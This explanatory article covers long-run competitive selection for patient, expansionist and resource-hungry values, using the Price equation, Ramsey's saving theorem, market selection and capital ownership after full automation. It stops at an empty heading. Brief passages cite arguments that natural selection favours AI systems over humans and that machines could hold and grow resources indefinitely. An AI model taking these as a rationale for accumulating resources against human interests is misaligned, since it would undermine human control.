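# Long-run competitive selection for patient, expansionist and resource-hungry values

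## The claim and the conditions it needs

People, firms and states differ in what they value, and some of those differences affect how fast their resources grow. The thesis of long-run competitive selection for values is that if some values lead actors to save more, multiply faster or claim more territory, the actors with those values will control a growing share of all resources and eventually almost all of them, whether or not anyone wants that outcome.

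Writers disagree about who would win. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming*, expects competition to favour groups that can plan for the distant future. He welcomes this because he thinks neglect of the long run is arguably the world's biggest problem today. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), worries about locust-like values, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

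### The premises

Set out as an argument, the thesis has four premises.

1. Agents differ in what they value.
2. Values persist: their holders live on, or pass the values faithfully to heirs, successors or copies.
3. Some values make their holders' wealth, numbers or territory grow faster than those of other agents.
4. Nothing resets the process before it runs its course.

If all four hold, agents with the faster-growing values end up with nearly everything. The first three are close to the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* quotes: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. Lewontin's conditions guarantee only that the mix of a population changes. The fourth premise, about resets, lets that change continue until the faster-growing agents hold nearly everything.

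None of this depends on biology. The standard tool is an equation due to George Price, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, one part is selection (some parents have more offspring than others) and the other is transmission (offspring differ from their parents). Write z for the trait and v for a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. Then

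change in average z = Cov(v, z) + E(v Δz),

where the covariance is the selection part and the last term, the average change from parent to offspring weighted by v, is the transmission part. Now let the "parents" be dollars. Score a dollar 1 if a patient owner holds it and 0 otherwise, and let its "offspring" be whatever it has become a year later. If patient and impatient owners start with half the money each, and their holdings grow at 4% and 3%, the patient share rises from 50% to about 50.24% in the first year. All of that is selection. If some patient owners die and leave their money to spendthrift heirs, the transmission term turns negative and can cancel the gain.

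*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* extends the same accounting to teaching, imitation and memory. Selection does not require scarcity either. In *Price's equation made clear*, Andy Gardner points out that natural selection occurs even among lineages that all grow exponentially, provided they grow at different rates. So the word "competitive" in the thesis is a little misleading, since shares can shift between agents who never meet. Whether the slower growers lose anything besides their share depends on whether resources run short.

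### What counts as the population

Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* includes nations, languages, religions, cities, firms and families among its candidate units of selection. Past competition has selected each for its ability to make later units resemble it. A value can last in a firm for longer than any of its employees live, and a religion can spread by conversion without any births.

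AI agents fit the scheme too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that each generation of AI systems need only resemble the last, which happens whenever developers modify or imitate an earlier system, or reuse its architecture and training data. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, measure the AI population in computing power. Each individual is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a lineage is a set of individuals with the same inherited policy. Small artificial populations of this kind already exist. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents that contribute to successful results accumulate wealth, survive longer and more often become the starting point for new agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the population is 512 simulated users of AI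 assistants, and less successful users copy the choices of more successful ones.

The most useful unit for a thesis about values is a piece of the resource (a dollar, a hectare, an hour of computing), labelled by the values that determine its use. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard to protect a child, the guard supplies the labour and the parent supplies the values. By this count, humans could lose every job to machines without their values losing any share of the resources, as long as the machines worked for them.

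### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose two holdings grow continuously at rates g₁ and g₂. The ratio between them after t years is its starting value multiplied by e^((g₁ − g₂)t), so only the gap between the rates matters. Two equal holdings reach a 99 to 1 split when the gap multiplied by t equals the natural logarithm of 99, which is about 4.6. At 4% against 3% this takes about 460 years. With a gap of 0.1 points it takes about 4,600. (Yearly compounding stretches the figures slightly, to 476 and 4,735.)

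| Starting share of the faster type | Gap of 1 point: years to half / to 99% | Gap of 0.1 points: years to half / to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 / 460 | 0 / 4,600 |
| 1% | 460 / 920 | 4,600 / 9,200 |
| One in a million | 1,380 / 1,840 | 13,800 / 18,400 |

Rarity costs surprisingly little. A type that starts out 10,000 times rarer than another needs only three times as long to reach half.

The slower holding need not shrink as its share falls. Over the 460 years in which its share drops from 50% to 1%, the 3% holding grows about 970,000-fold. A gap of a tenth of a point would take about 4,600 years to produce the same shift. At 3% a year, a holding would multiply by about 10⁶⁰ in that time, but the Earth contains only some 10⁵⁰ atoms. Most of the shift would therefore have to happen after material growth had stopped. It still could, provided the physical limit lowered both growth rates equally,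 but from then on every gain for the faster type would be an absolute loss for the slower one.

Real growth is also uneven, so "faster" has to mean a higher average *logarithmic* growth rate. Lo and Zhao prove that when lineages face random shocks, the relative size of two types eventually follows the gap between these averages, while chance fluctuations grow with the square root of time. For example, if the yearly difference in growth between two holdings has a standard deviation of 20 points, typical fluctuations outweigh a one-point gap for about 400 years and a 0.1-point gap for about 40,000.

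Averaging logarithms also penalises ruin. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine an environment that rewards one action in 80% of generations and the opposite action in the other 20%. In each generation, the same action is rewarded for every copy of an agent, and copies that take the other action leave no successors. An agent that always takes the more frequently rewarded action succeeds 80% of the time, but a single bad generation wipes out its whole line. The line that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80 to 20, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. Selection may well therefore work against values that push their holders to stake everything on the highest average return, even if those values are greedy.

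Suppose a fraction u of the faster type's wealth leaks each year to heirs with ordinary values, and none flows back. The faster type's share then levels off at 1 − u/gap, where the gap is the difference in annual growth rates. With a one-point gap and a leak of 0.2% a year (about 6% per thirty-year generation), the share levels off at 80%. A leak of 1% a year (roughly a quarter of the wealth per generation) removes the advantage altogether. If the gap is only 0.1 points, a leak of 3% per generation is enough to do so, and rich families have often leaked more than that. The simulated AI users behave similarly. Random changes keep entering the population, so no type takes over completely and the mix fluctuates around an equilibrium.

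When an idea makes people patient, the benefits may be especially likely to go to people who don't hold it. In *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson considered an idea that could lead its present host to consume less for the benefit of a future host. If the future host has only a 10% chance of holding the idea, selection favors more impatience in the idea than in a gene, which has an even chance of passing to each child.

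To count as a reset, an event must either redistribute property regardless of its owners' values or change which values grow fastest. A catastrophe that destroys half of everyone's property doesn't count, because each type keeps the same share of what remains. If a reset restored equal shares between two types every century, a type whose property grew one percentage point a year faster would never hold more than 73%. Hanson himself, in *The past and future of good and evil*, thinks that insular, fertile groups such as the Amish might replace the present civilization, and that later civilizations might rise and fall in turn. Such a replacement would show selection favoring fertility, and it would quite possibly also reset the distribution of capital.

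### Patience, resource hunger and expansion

Discussions of the thesis often conflate three traits. Patience is a low discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent reduces the value it places on future benefits. Resource-hungry values are those that no amount of resources can satisfy. Expansionist values lead their holders to seek more territory, descendants or copies, as an end or as a means. Four imaginary characters show how an agent can have some of these traits without the others.

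| | Patient | Resource-hungry | Expansionist | What can grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monk who wants little | Yes | No | No | An endowment, if he reinvests the income |
| A conqueror who spends all tribute at once | No | No | Yes | Territory |
| A miser who never spends | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Capital |
| A large family that lives modestly | Not necessarily | No | Yes | Number of people |

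Patience affects an agent's share of the world's wealth only through the saving rate, the fraction of income that the agent reinvests instead of consuming. A monk who lives on alms may care as much about the year 3000 as about tomorrow, but his share stays at zero. If he owned an estate and wanted to keep a library open for a thousand years, he would reinvest most of the rent, and his holding would outgrow those of other owners who earn the same return. Economists have a theorem in which the most patient saver ends up with all the capital.

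The miser gets the same result without patience. He enjoys having the hoard today, so he would not spend it even if he did not care about the future. If he lends the money at interest, it grows exactly as a very patient investor's would. Selection works on what agents do, and Hanson's *On Evolved Values* claims only that evolved creatures *behave* as if they valued having many descendants, at least in the environments that shaped them. A world full of high savers therefore would not show whether they were patient or merely acquisitive.

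The conqueror wants to rule more provinces, even barren ones, and spends everything in his treasury each year. His type spreads where land is easier to seize than to defend, and fails where defence is easy. Resource hunger and expansionism are most alike in his case, since land is a resource, but he wants to rule and has no interest in money.

Finally, suppose that each couple in the large family raises four children, who each do the same, while the rest of the population stays constant. The family's descendants double every generation. With 25-year generations, they go from 1% of the population to parity with everyone else in under 170 years, without conquest or any saving beyond what the next generation needs. If the family's total wealth stays constant, its wealth per person halves each generation even as its share of the population grows, so anyone who claims that a trait "wins" has to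 specify what it gains a larger share of.

### Evolutionary futures and what could prevent one

Guive Assadi (2025), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the wider worry an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The comparison is with the world the dominant actors would have brought about if they had been able to choose before the competition began. A compromise they would have accepted counts as chosen, even if it leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming, which he attributes to competition over territory.

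Evolutionary futures overlap only partly with selection on values. Competition can force a practice on people without changing their values, as it would if everyone adopted a technology they hated in order to keep up. And if patient agents came to own the world and most people today would have approved, values would have been selected, but the result would not be an evolutionary future.

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent such a future:

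- **A world government** could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but have unwanted long-run effects. It would also have to last. One that dissolved after a million years would have covered a tiny part of the time for which the Earth can support life.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could achieve the same without a single ruler. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and policed the scheme themselves.
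- **A strong defensive advantage** would let communities ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept a way of life that farmers had displaced elsewhere.

The first two stop the faster type from using its advantage. Defence lets the slower type keep what it has, but its share still falls while others fill unclaimed territory. Defence may therefore be enough for someone who wants to preserve a way of life, but not for someone who cares how most of the universe's resources are used.

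Assadi turns the list into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, its probability is at least the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination given that, times the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. He sets extinction aside and corrects for it separately. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance must accept a probability of at least 12.5%. Getting the bound below 1% takes close to 80% confidence in each safeguard. The bound depends heavily on the assumption of inevitability, though, and competition could also die out through leaks and resets like those above.

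One objection is that the modern world does not look like the product of such a process. Many costly practices survive, and countries seem to copy one another more than they replace one another. Assadi replies that rapid technological change may be hiding the selection, because institutions that do well at one level of technology have no time to spread before the next level changes what works. If technological change slows, they may have that time again. A simple calculation partly supports him. A type that held 1% of the world's capital 250 years ago, and whose capital has since grown one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, would hold about 11% today. With an advantage of 0.1 points, it would still hold less than 1.3%, a change too small for historians to notice.

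There is more direct evidence that patience, at least, has not won yet. Hanson observes in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that financial returns have long stayed well above growth rates, so a patient organisation could buy future influence cheaply by saving. He asks why hardly any do. His possible explanations are that genes still set human discount rates, that people make bad long-term plans and steal from long-term funds, and that cultures have yet to find reliable ways around both problems. He leans towards the last. If he is right, variation is missing, since there may be almost no effectively patient organisations for selection to favour. As Lo and Zhao note of their own model, selection cannot produce a type that is absent from the population.

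## Why the most patient saver ends up owning the capital

The theorem about patient savers began as a conjecture on the last page of Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a paper about how much a country should save. Ramsey imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. Every family could reach "bliss", the greatest enjoyment it is capable of, on some finite income, and none could survive on less than a subsistence income. Once the economy has stopped changing, a family whose discount rate is below the interest rate must be at bliss, because otherwise it would still be raising its spending. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate must be at subsistence, because otherwise it would still be cutting back. Society would therefore split in two, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

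Ramsey's thrifty class can include many families with different discount rates, since each stops accumulating once it reaches "bliss", the point at which it has enough. Later economists mostly dropped bliss and assumed that people always want more. Under that assumption, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, or several households share it if they are equally patient.

### The derivation

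Suppose a household can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. Lending gives it more to spend next year, at the interest rate r, but it values next year's enjoyment less, at its discount rate ρ. If r is higher than ρ, waiting pays, and the household moves spending from the present to the future. It stops when it has so much to spend later that an extra dollar then is no longer worth the wait. Economists call the value of a little extra consumption its marginal utility, and at the best plan

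growth rate of marginal utility = ρ − r.

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The condition then becomes

growth rate of consumption = r − ρ.

Two such households might live in the same economy, a patient one with a discount rate of 2% and an impatient one with a discount rate of 4%. Both can lend at the same interest rate. If that rate starts at 5%, the patient household's consumption grows by 3% a year and the impatient one's by 1%. The interest rate falls as capital builds up, because capital earns less the more of it there is. Once the rate drops below 4%, the impatient household starts to cut its consumption, while the patient one is still increasing its own.

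The economy can settle only when the interest rate equals the lowest discount rate of any household, which here is the patient household's 2%. At a higher interest rate, the patient household would keep raising its consumption, and at a lower one, both households would run down their capital. At 2%, every household with a higher discount rate prefers to spend what it owns.

### How fast the impatient household loses its wealth

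Subtracting one household's growth rate from the other's cancels out the interest rate. So as long as both households can borrow and lend freely, the impatient one's consumption relative to the patient one's falls by 2% a year, halving about every 35 years, however the interest rate changes.

Suppose the interest rate has already settled at 2%, and the impatient household owns capital worth 12.5 years of its wages. If the law forbids borrowing, its best plan is to start by spending twice its wage and then cut its spending by 2% a year. After about 35 years the capital is gone and consumption has fallen to the wage, where it stays. Even capital worth a thousand years of wages would last only about 187 years.

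If the household may borrow against all its future wages, it can start by spending twice its wage, even if it owns nothing. After 35 years it owes 25 years' wages. Its consumption keeps halving as the debt grows towards 50 years' wages, when interest would absorb the entire wage. Ramsey described the same process, in which credit runs out when the interest leaves the borrower barely enough to live on. The ban on borrowing keeps the impatient household's consumption from falling below its wage.

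That floor may be quite high. Suppose the two households do equal work, capital earns a fixed third of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. In the final state the patient household owns all the capital but consumes only about 29% more than the other, because wages make up two-thirds of output and interest after depreciation makes up less than a tenth. The gap would be much larger if machines replaced labour and wages disappeared.

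### What the proofs added

Ramsey's argument applies only to an economy that has stopped changing. It does not show that an economy starting in any other state would ever reach that equilibrium, and Ramsey thought this might take centuries. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, trace how later work filled the gap.

Robert Becker (1980) added the ban on borrowing and proved that the economy has exactly one constant equilibrium, in which the most patient household owns everything and all others live on their wages. Truman Bewley (1982) studied an economy without the ban and proved something harsher. After a finite time, all households but the most patient consume nothing at all. (With log utility they would only approach zero, because the last scraps of consumption are too valuable to give up.)

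Mitra and Sorger kept Becker's ban on borrowing but used continuous time, as Ramsey had. They proved that in every equilibrium, from any starting point, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Wages, interest and everyone's consumption then converge to the constant values in Becker's model.

The first half of the proof works by contradiction. Suppose an impatient household held some capital forever. Its marginal utility would then grow faster than the patient household's, by the gap between their discount rates. The patient household's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because the economy can produce only so much for it to consume. The impatient household's marginal utility would therefore rise without limit, and its consumption would shrink to nothing. But it earns a wage that never falls below some positive level, so it would be better off spending that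 wage. It must therefore run out of capital at some point, and run out again if it ever rebuilds its savings. The rest of the proof shows that it eventually stops rebuilding them.

### When impatient households keep some capital

That last step can fail if households act at separate dates, say once a year. Becker and Ciprian Foias (1987) proved that every impatient household in this version still runs out of capital repeatedly, though it may own some in between. In an example by Michael Stern, no household's capital settles towards zero. In another, by Becker and colleagues (2012), even the most patient household repeatedly runs out. These economies cycle, sometimes chaotically. An impatient household may well save in a good year if it expects lower wages the next, and a cycle can keep bringing such years. Mitra and Sorger's result suggests that the exceptions depend heavily on having households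 act at separate dates, so they are weak evidence that impatient households would keep their wealth in practice.

Mortality is a more serious problem for the theorem. Elsewhere in his paper, Ramsey considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start work with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. Anyone whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves when young and spends when old. Each such group owns some capital at any given time, and how much depends on the interest rate, but nobody lives long enough to acquire all of it.

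In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), a constant fraction of the population dies each period and leaves its wealth to heirs whose patience is drawn at random. Patient people accumulate wealth while they live, and they retire on their investments if they live long enough. Impatient people who live long enough end up with only their wages. Because a patient person's fortune may pass to an impatient heir, one type never ends up owning all the wealth. The risk of death also makes people act less patiently, because in this model they do not value what they leave behind. Someone who values next year's benefits at 98% of this year's, and who has a 2% yearly chance of dying, needs an interest rate above 4.1% to accumulate wealth.

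Random inheritance matters less the more closely heirs resemble their parents. The earlier example of 2% and 4% discounters shows this if we ignore wages and assume that 2% of each group dies every year. If heirs are equally likely to be of either type, the patient type's share of wealth levels off at about 71%. If nine heirs in ten have their parent's discount rate, it levels off at about 91%.

New arrivals have a similar effect even when nobody dies. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy where new households keep arriving without wealth and existing households take no account of them. Less patient households may then own capital permanently, because the newcomers spread the capital stock more thinly, which keeps the interest rate above the lowest discount rate. For example, with log utility and entry of 1% a year,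 the interest rate settles between 2% and 3% if the most patient households discount at 2%. Households with a discount rate of 2.2% might then accumulate too, but households at 4% could not. Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can move an economy from ownership by the most patient alone to this wider ownership, probably because each policy raises the return savers receive.

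All these models treat patience as a fixed trait of a person. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi 2019) also describes models that let it vary. If people become less patient as they consume more, several households can coexist, since each gets richer only until its discount rate matches the interest rate. Andolfatto and Redekop object that wealthy people show no tendency to accumulate less as they grow richer. Several models assume instead that wealth makes people more patient, and these tend to produce poverty traps. In Hayashi's own model, families can buy patience, for instance through education. Those that start with enough patience and capital invest in both, while the others let their patience decay and fall behind. Society again splits into two classes, but here a family's patience is partly a result of its wealth, so finding that rich people are patient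 would not show that wealth had gone to people who were already patient.

*Time Preference And The Distributions Of Wealth And Income* stops the collapse in another way, by assuming that people enjoy owning wealth for its own sake. An impatient household then keeps part of its capital, because the pleasure of owning it makes up for the low interest. The miser of the previous section is an extreme case of this preference.

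### Growth and slow satiation

Ramsey's economy eventually stops growing. If it kept growing by g a year, a household would need its consumption to grow by g as well just to keep its share, and the value it places on extra consumption would fall as it got richer. How fast that value falls depends on the curvature of its utility, γ. With γ = 1, which is the logarithmic case, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. The rule for consumption becomes

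growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ.

A household keeps pace with an economy growing at rate g when the interest rate is r = ρ + γg. The household with the lowest ρ + γg can keep pace at a lower interest rate than any other. In the long run, its saving pushes the interest rate down to that level, and everyone else's share of the capital dwindles.

Suppose household A has a discount rate of 2% and a curvature of 1, while household B has a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 2. B is more patient.

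| Growth of the economy | A's total (ρ + γg) | B's total (ρ + γg) | Who gains share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% | B |
| 1% | 3% | 3% | Neither |
| 2% | 4% | 5% | A |
| 3% | 5% | 7% | A |

With 2% growth, the interest rate ends up at 4%. A's consumption then grows by 2% a year and B's by only 1.5%, so B's share halves about every 139 years, although B keeps getting richer. B cares more about the future than A does, but expects to be rich by then and so sees less reason to save.

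A household with zero curvature would value its billionth dollar as much as its first. Its total equals its discount rate, whatever the growth rate. At 2% growth, it would outlast A even with a discount rate of 3.5%, which few people would call patient. Such a household is the closest these models come to an agent with resource-hungry values. Ramsey's bliss is the opposite extreme, where a family has no use for more.

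Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive a version of this condition for an uncertain economy. Curvature matters because it reflects how willing a household is to accept uneven consumption over time. They point out that it would matter in the same way without any risk, so reading it as dislike of risk is misleading. The condition reverses when the economy shrinks. If resources decline fast enough, the household with the more sharply curved utility wins, because it saves in expectation of being poor.

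The advantage of slow satiation therefore lasts only as long as growth does. With the numbers above, each year without growth would undo one year of 2% growth. If physical limits stop growth for good, the discount rate alone will again determine who ends up owning the capital. B would then in time recover everything it had lost to A, provided it still had some capital when growth stopped.

### Selection for accurate beliefs

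So far we have assumed that everyone knows the future. When people have to bet on it, wealth also flows to those who predict it well. Blume and Easley show this with a simple market in which one of two events happens each period. For each event, traders can buy a security that pays a dollar if that event happens. A trader with log utility consumes a fixed fraction of her wealth and divides the rest between the two securities in proportion to how likely she thinks each event is. The price of each security then equals the average probability that traders assign to its event, weighted by their wealth.

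Suppose the first event has a 60% chance each year. One trader knows this, another thinks it is 50%, and they start with equal wealth. The security for the first event costs 55 cents. If the event happens, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth rises to 54.5%. If it doesn't, her share falls to 44.4%. She loses more when the event doesn't happen than she gains when it does, but it happens more often than not, and on average her wealth outgrows the other trader's by about 2% a year. Wealth moves between the traders just as a statistician using Bayes' rule would move confidence between their forecasts.

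This 2% is the relative entropy of the mistaken belief, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities lies from the truth. For an economy that does not grow, Blume and Easley add it to the discount rate. (Their survival index is this sum with the opposite sign, so traders need to maximise it.) A trader whose total is above the lowest one in the market loses everything in the long run. So a trader who discounts at 2% and mistakes a 60% chance for an even one once a year does no better than an accurate trader who discounts at 4%. If the bet came up every month, the mistake would add about 24 points a year, and differences in patience would hardly matter.

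*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives the general result for markets where people can trade on every possible event. If total resources stay within fixed bounds, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives, regardless of attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley's 1992 paper instead compared rules for saving and investing directly, whatever the reasons behind them. In that paper, the trader who wins saves the largest fraction of her wealth and divides it among securities in line with the true probabilities. A perfectly rational trader with a different investment rule can lose to an irrational one. The results differ partly because traders in the later paper also choose how much to save, which can make up for a cautious or bold portfolio.

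Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines these factors in a model of an economy whose growth investors may misjudge. Each investor has an index that depends on patience, accuracy and risk aversion (the curvature γ above), and only an investor with the lowest index survives. Investors with wrong beliefs cannot last if everyone has the same preferences, but if preferences differ, enough patience can make up for wrong beliefs. Easley and Yang similarly find that investors who are especially averse to losses, a trait that would otherwise drive them out, can survive if they are also more patient. A market that selects for patience therefore also preserves the most patient investors' other beliefs and preferences, including mistaken beliefs.

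Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to a theorem in the 2006 paper on when a trader's wealth share must vanish if traders learn and differ in patience. The result for fixed beliefs, including the example above, does not depend on that theorem because it follows from the law of large numbers.

Selection among traders who learn can also be slow. If two traders will both discover the truth but one has an extra unknown quantity to estimate, the extra unknown eventually ruins her. Her wealth relative to the other trader's shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of bets, so after 10,000 bets it has fallen by a factor of about 100. A steady gap of two percentage points a year in wealth growth would take 230 years to produce the same loss.

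The conclusions also depend on traders being able to bet against people who are wrong. Blume and Easley describe an asset that doubles the money of anyone who buys it. One trader knows this, but another believes it triples the money. The optimist saves more because he expects a better return, and no available contract lets the accurate trader profit from his error. Her share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods. They also report an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky security, and a trader who is both patient and correct is driven out. This is a serious limit on the theorem, for patience as well as accuracy, because real markets do not allow bets on everything.

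### Property, lifespans and heirs

The derivation assumes that the patient household can keep its capital for centuries and earn the same return as everyone else. Taxes could easily make that assumption false. For the households that discount at 2% and 4%, a wealth tax two percentage points a year higher on the patient household would cancel its advantage and keep their relative consumption constant.

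Debt law also determines how much the impatient can lose. In *Ramsey Equilibrium With Liberal Borrowing*, Becker and Borissov (2015) find that looser borrowing limits make wealth more unequal in the steady state. Bewley's result, in which impatient households end up with nothing to consume, requires that they can sign away all their future wages and that creditors can collect indefinitely. Bankruptcy and rules that stop debts from passing to children prevent this. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue that limits on borrowing and trade can be desirable when people disagree about the future, because those who are wrong may otherwise bet away what they have.

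Nobody lives forever, so the "household" has to be a family or some other lasting body. For a family to behave as the theorem requires, each generation must care about the next almost as much as about itself. Suppose parents value their children's welfare half as much as their own, and generations are 30 years apart. Over the long run, this adds 2.3 percentage points to the family's annual discount rate. A family that discounts at 2% within each lifetime would then discount at more than 4% across generations, and would lose to a family that discounts at 4% but values its children's welfare as much as its own. How much people care about their descendants may therefore matter more than how patient they are with their own money.

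The heirs must also share their ancestors' patience, or at least be unable to spend the capital. Hayashi notes that if every household starts with the same wages and capital, none need envy another's plan, because the impatient ones consume more in the early years. But when a household is a line of descendants, the early members of an impatient family do the extra consuming and the later ones inherit less, and nobody chooses which family or generation to be born into.

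## Who owns the capital once machines replace labour

In Ramsey's economy the most patient household ends up with all the capital, but most income still goes to wages, because production needs workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what happens when production no longer needs them. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy in which machines can do all the work.

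### How scarce labour holds capital back

When the rich accumulate more capital, each unit of it earns less, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Wages rise because each worker has more equipment to use. Trammell and Patel picture a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging a new oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before.

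Whether capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and capital per worker then grows tenfold, with nothing else changing. Under the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts capital's share to about 5%, while an elasticity of 2 raises it to about 61%. Piketty's account requires an elasticity above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence against an elasticity that high, at least for the United States.

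This correction limits capital's income, but as the previous section showed, it does not stop patient people from ending up with the capital. Everyone else can earn an income from labour that does not depend on inheritance, so a family that has lost everything can start saving again.

### What full automation changes

Once machines can do every job, including building more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce. Returns stay high as capital accumulates, and capital owners' share of income approaches 100%.

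Trammell and Patel estimate the effect on inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth were a slice of the same global fund, full automation would therefore raise the income figure to about 0.75. But much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Company shares, which would gain more, have a Gini coefficient of at least 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of them, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

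It would settle there only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to keep differing. The rich have historically saved more, and large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

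When all income comes from capital, a holding's growth rate is its return multiplied by its owner's saving rate. If two equally rich families both earn 10%, and one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 80%, their holdings grow at 9% and 8%. That one-point gap takes 460 years to produce a 99 to 1 split. If they earn 50%, the gap is five points and the same split takes 92 years. A family that squanders its capital has no wages from which to rebuild it, and a gifted founder cannot start from nothing because machines that somebody already owns now do the work of entrepreneurs.

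Trammell and Patel conclude that the world would end up belonging to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind their heirs to do the same. The right amount of risk is roughly that given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithmic growth of wealth. They expect wider use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the principal, and expect more wealth to build up in charitable foundations that spend slowly. American law makes foundations pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a fund with an annual return many times higher.

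People could start competing for wealth before machines replace labour. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households who expect AI to take over all work and the earnings from that work to be divided in proportion to people's wealth at that moment. The households compete to save more for a larger share, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Because the households are identical, none of them gets a larger share. High saving in such a period would therefore be poor evidence that patient people were gaining wealth relative to others.

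### Why past fortunes dissipated

If the people who save most end up owning most of the capital, the heirs of the great fortunes of 1900 should own far more than they do. In June 2026, Patel asked Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, about this. Trammell replied that some people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but that "dissipation shocks" broke up their fortunes. Children squandered the money they inherited, foundations spent what they were left, and wars and taxes took more.

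Even careful heirs found it hard to keep up with the economy. Patel pointed out that a very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created since. A family that didn't invest in those few firms saw its wealth stagnate, and before index funds there was no easy way to own a share of the whole economy. He said the Rockefellers would be trillionaires by now if their wealth had grown as fast as the economy. He worries that private AI companies are making broad ownership harder again. Trammell expects the long trend towards easier indexing to continue, because private firms still make up well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies.

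In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) begins with a model he calls naive, in which resources are labelled by the values they serve. Holders who care mostly about the future reinvest everything, while others spend part of what they have and lose share each year. Eventually holders with extremely patient values have the great majority of resources, and the distribution freezes, so whoever has 1% keeps 1%, perhaps until some of the holders stop being patient. Christiano gives four reasons why the world does not work like this. He attributes most of the difference to the fact that people are the most valuable resource in the world and nobody can own the next generation of them. He argues that machine intelligence could reverse each of the four.

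| Why the model fails today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Children often do not share their parents' values | Owners could set the values of the machines they build |
| Someone with 1% of the capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most of it goes to wages | Someone with 1% of the machines would also receive 1% of the income from labour |
| Governments tax or confiscate large holdings | Machines might gain political representation, so redistribution need not work against their values |
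| Owners die, and the managers who follow them want slightly different things | A machine with exactly the owner's values could manage the holding indefinitely |

The first section described how disloyal heirs and managers divert wealth from its owners' aims. Machine managers could nearly eliminate this loss, but only if their builders can reliably give them the intended values, which Christiano thinks probable in the long run. The political argument is weaker. Human voters would have good reason to deny machines the vote, since owners could otherwise buy votes by building more machines.

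Christiano thinks random gains and losses would not stop the distribution of wealth from freezing. If windfalls went to random people, owners could profit by creating more people, which is possible in the world he describes. He does not consider the possibility that large holdings earn higher returns than small ones. If Trammell and Patel are right that they do, wealth would keep concentrating even among equally patient owners.

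### Whether property rights would last

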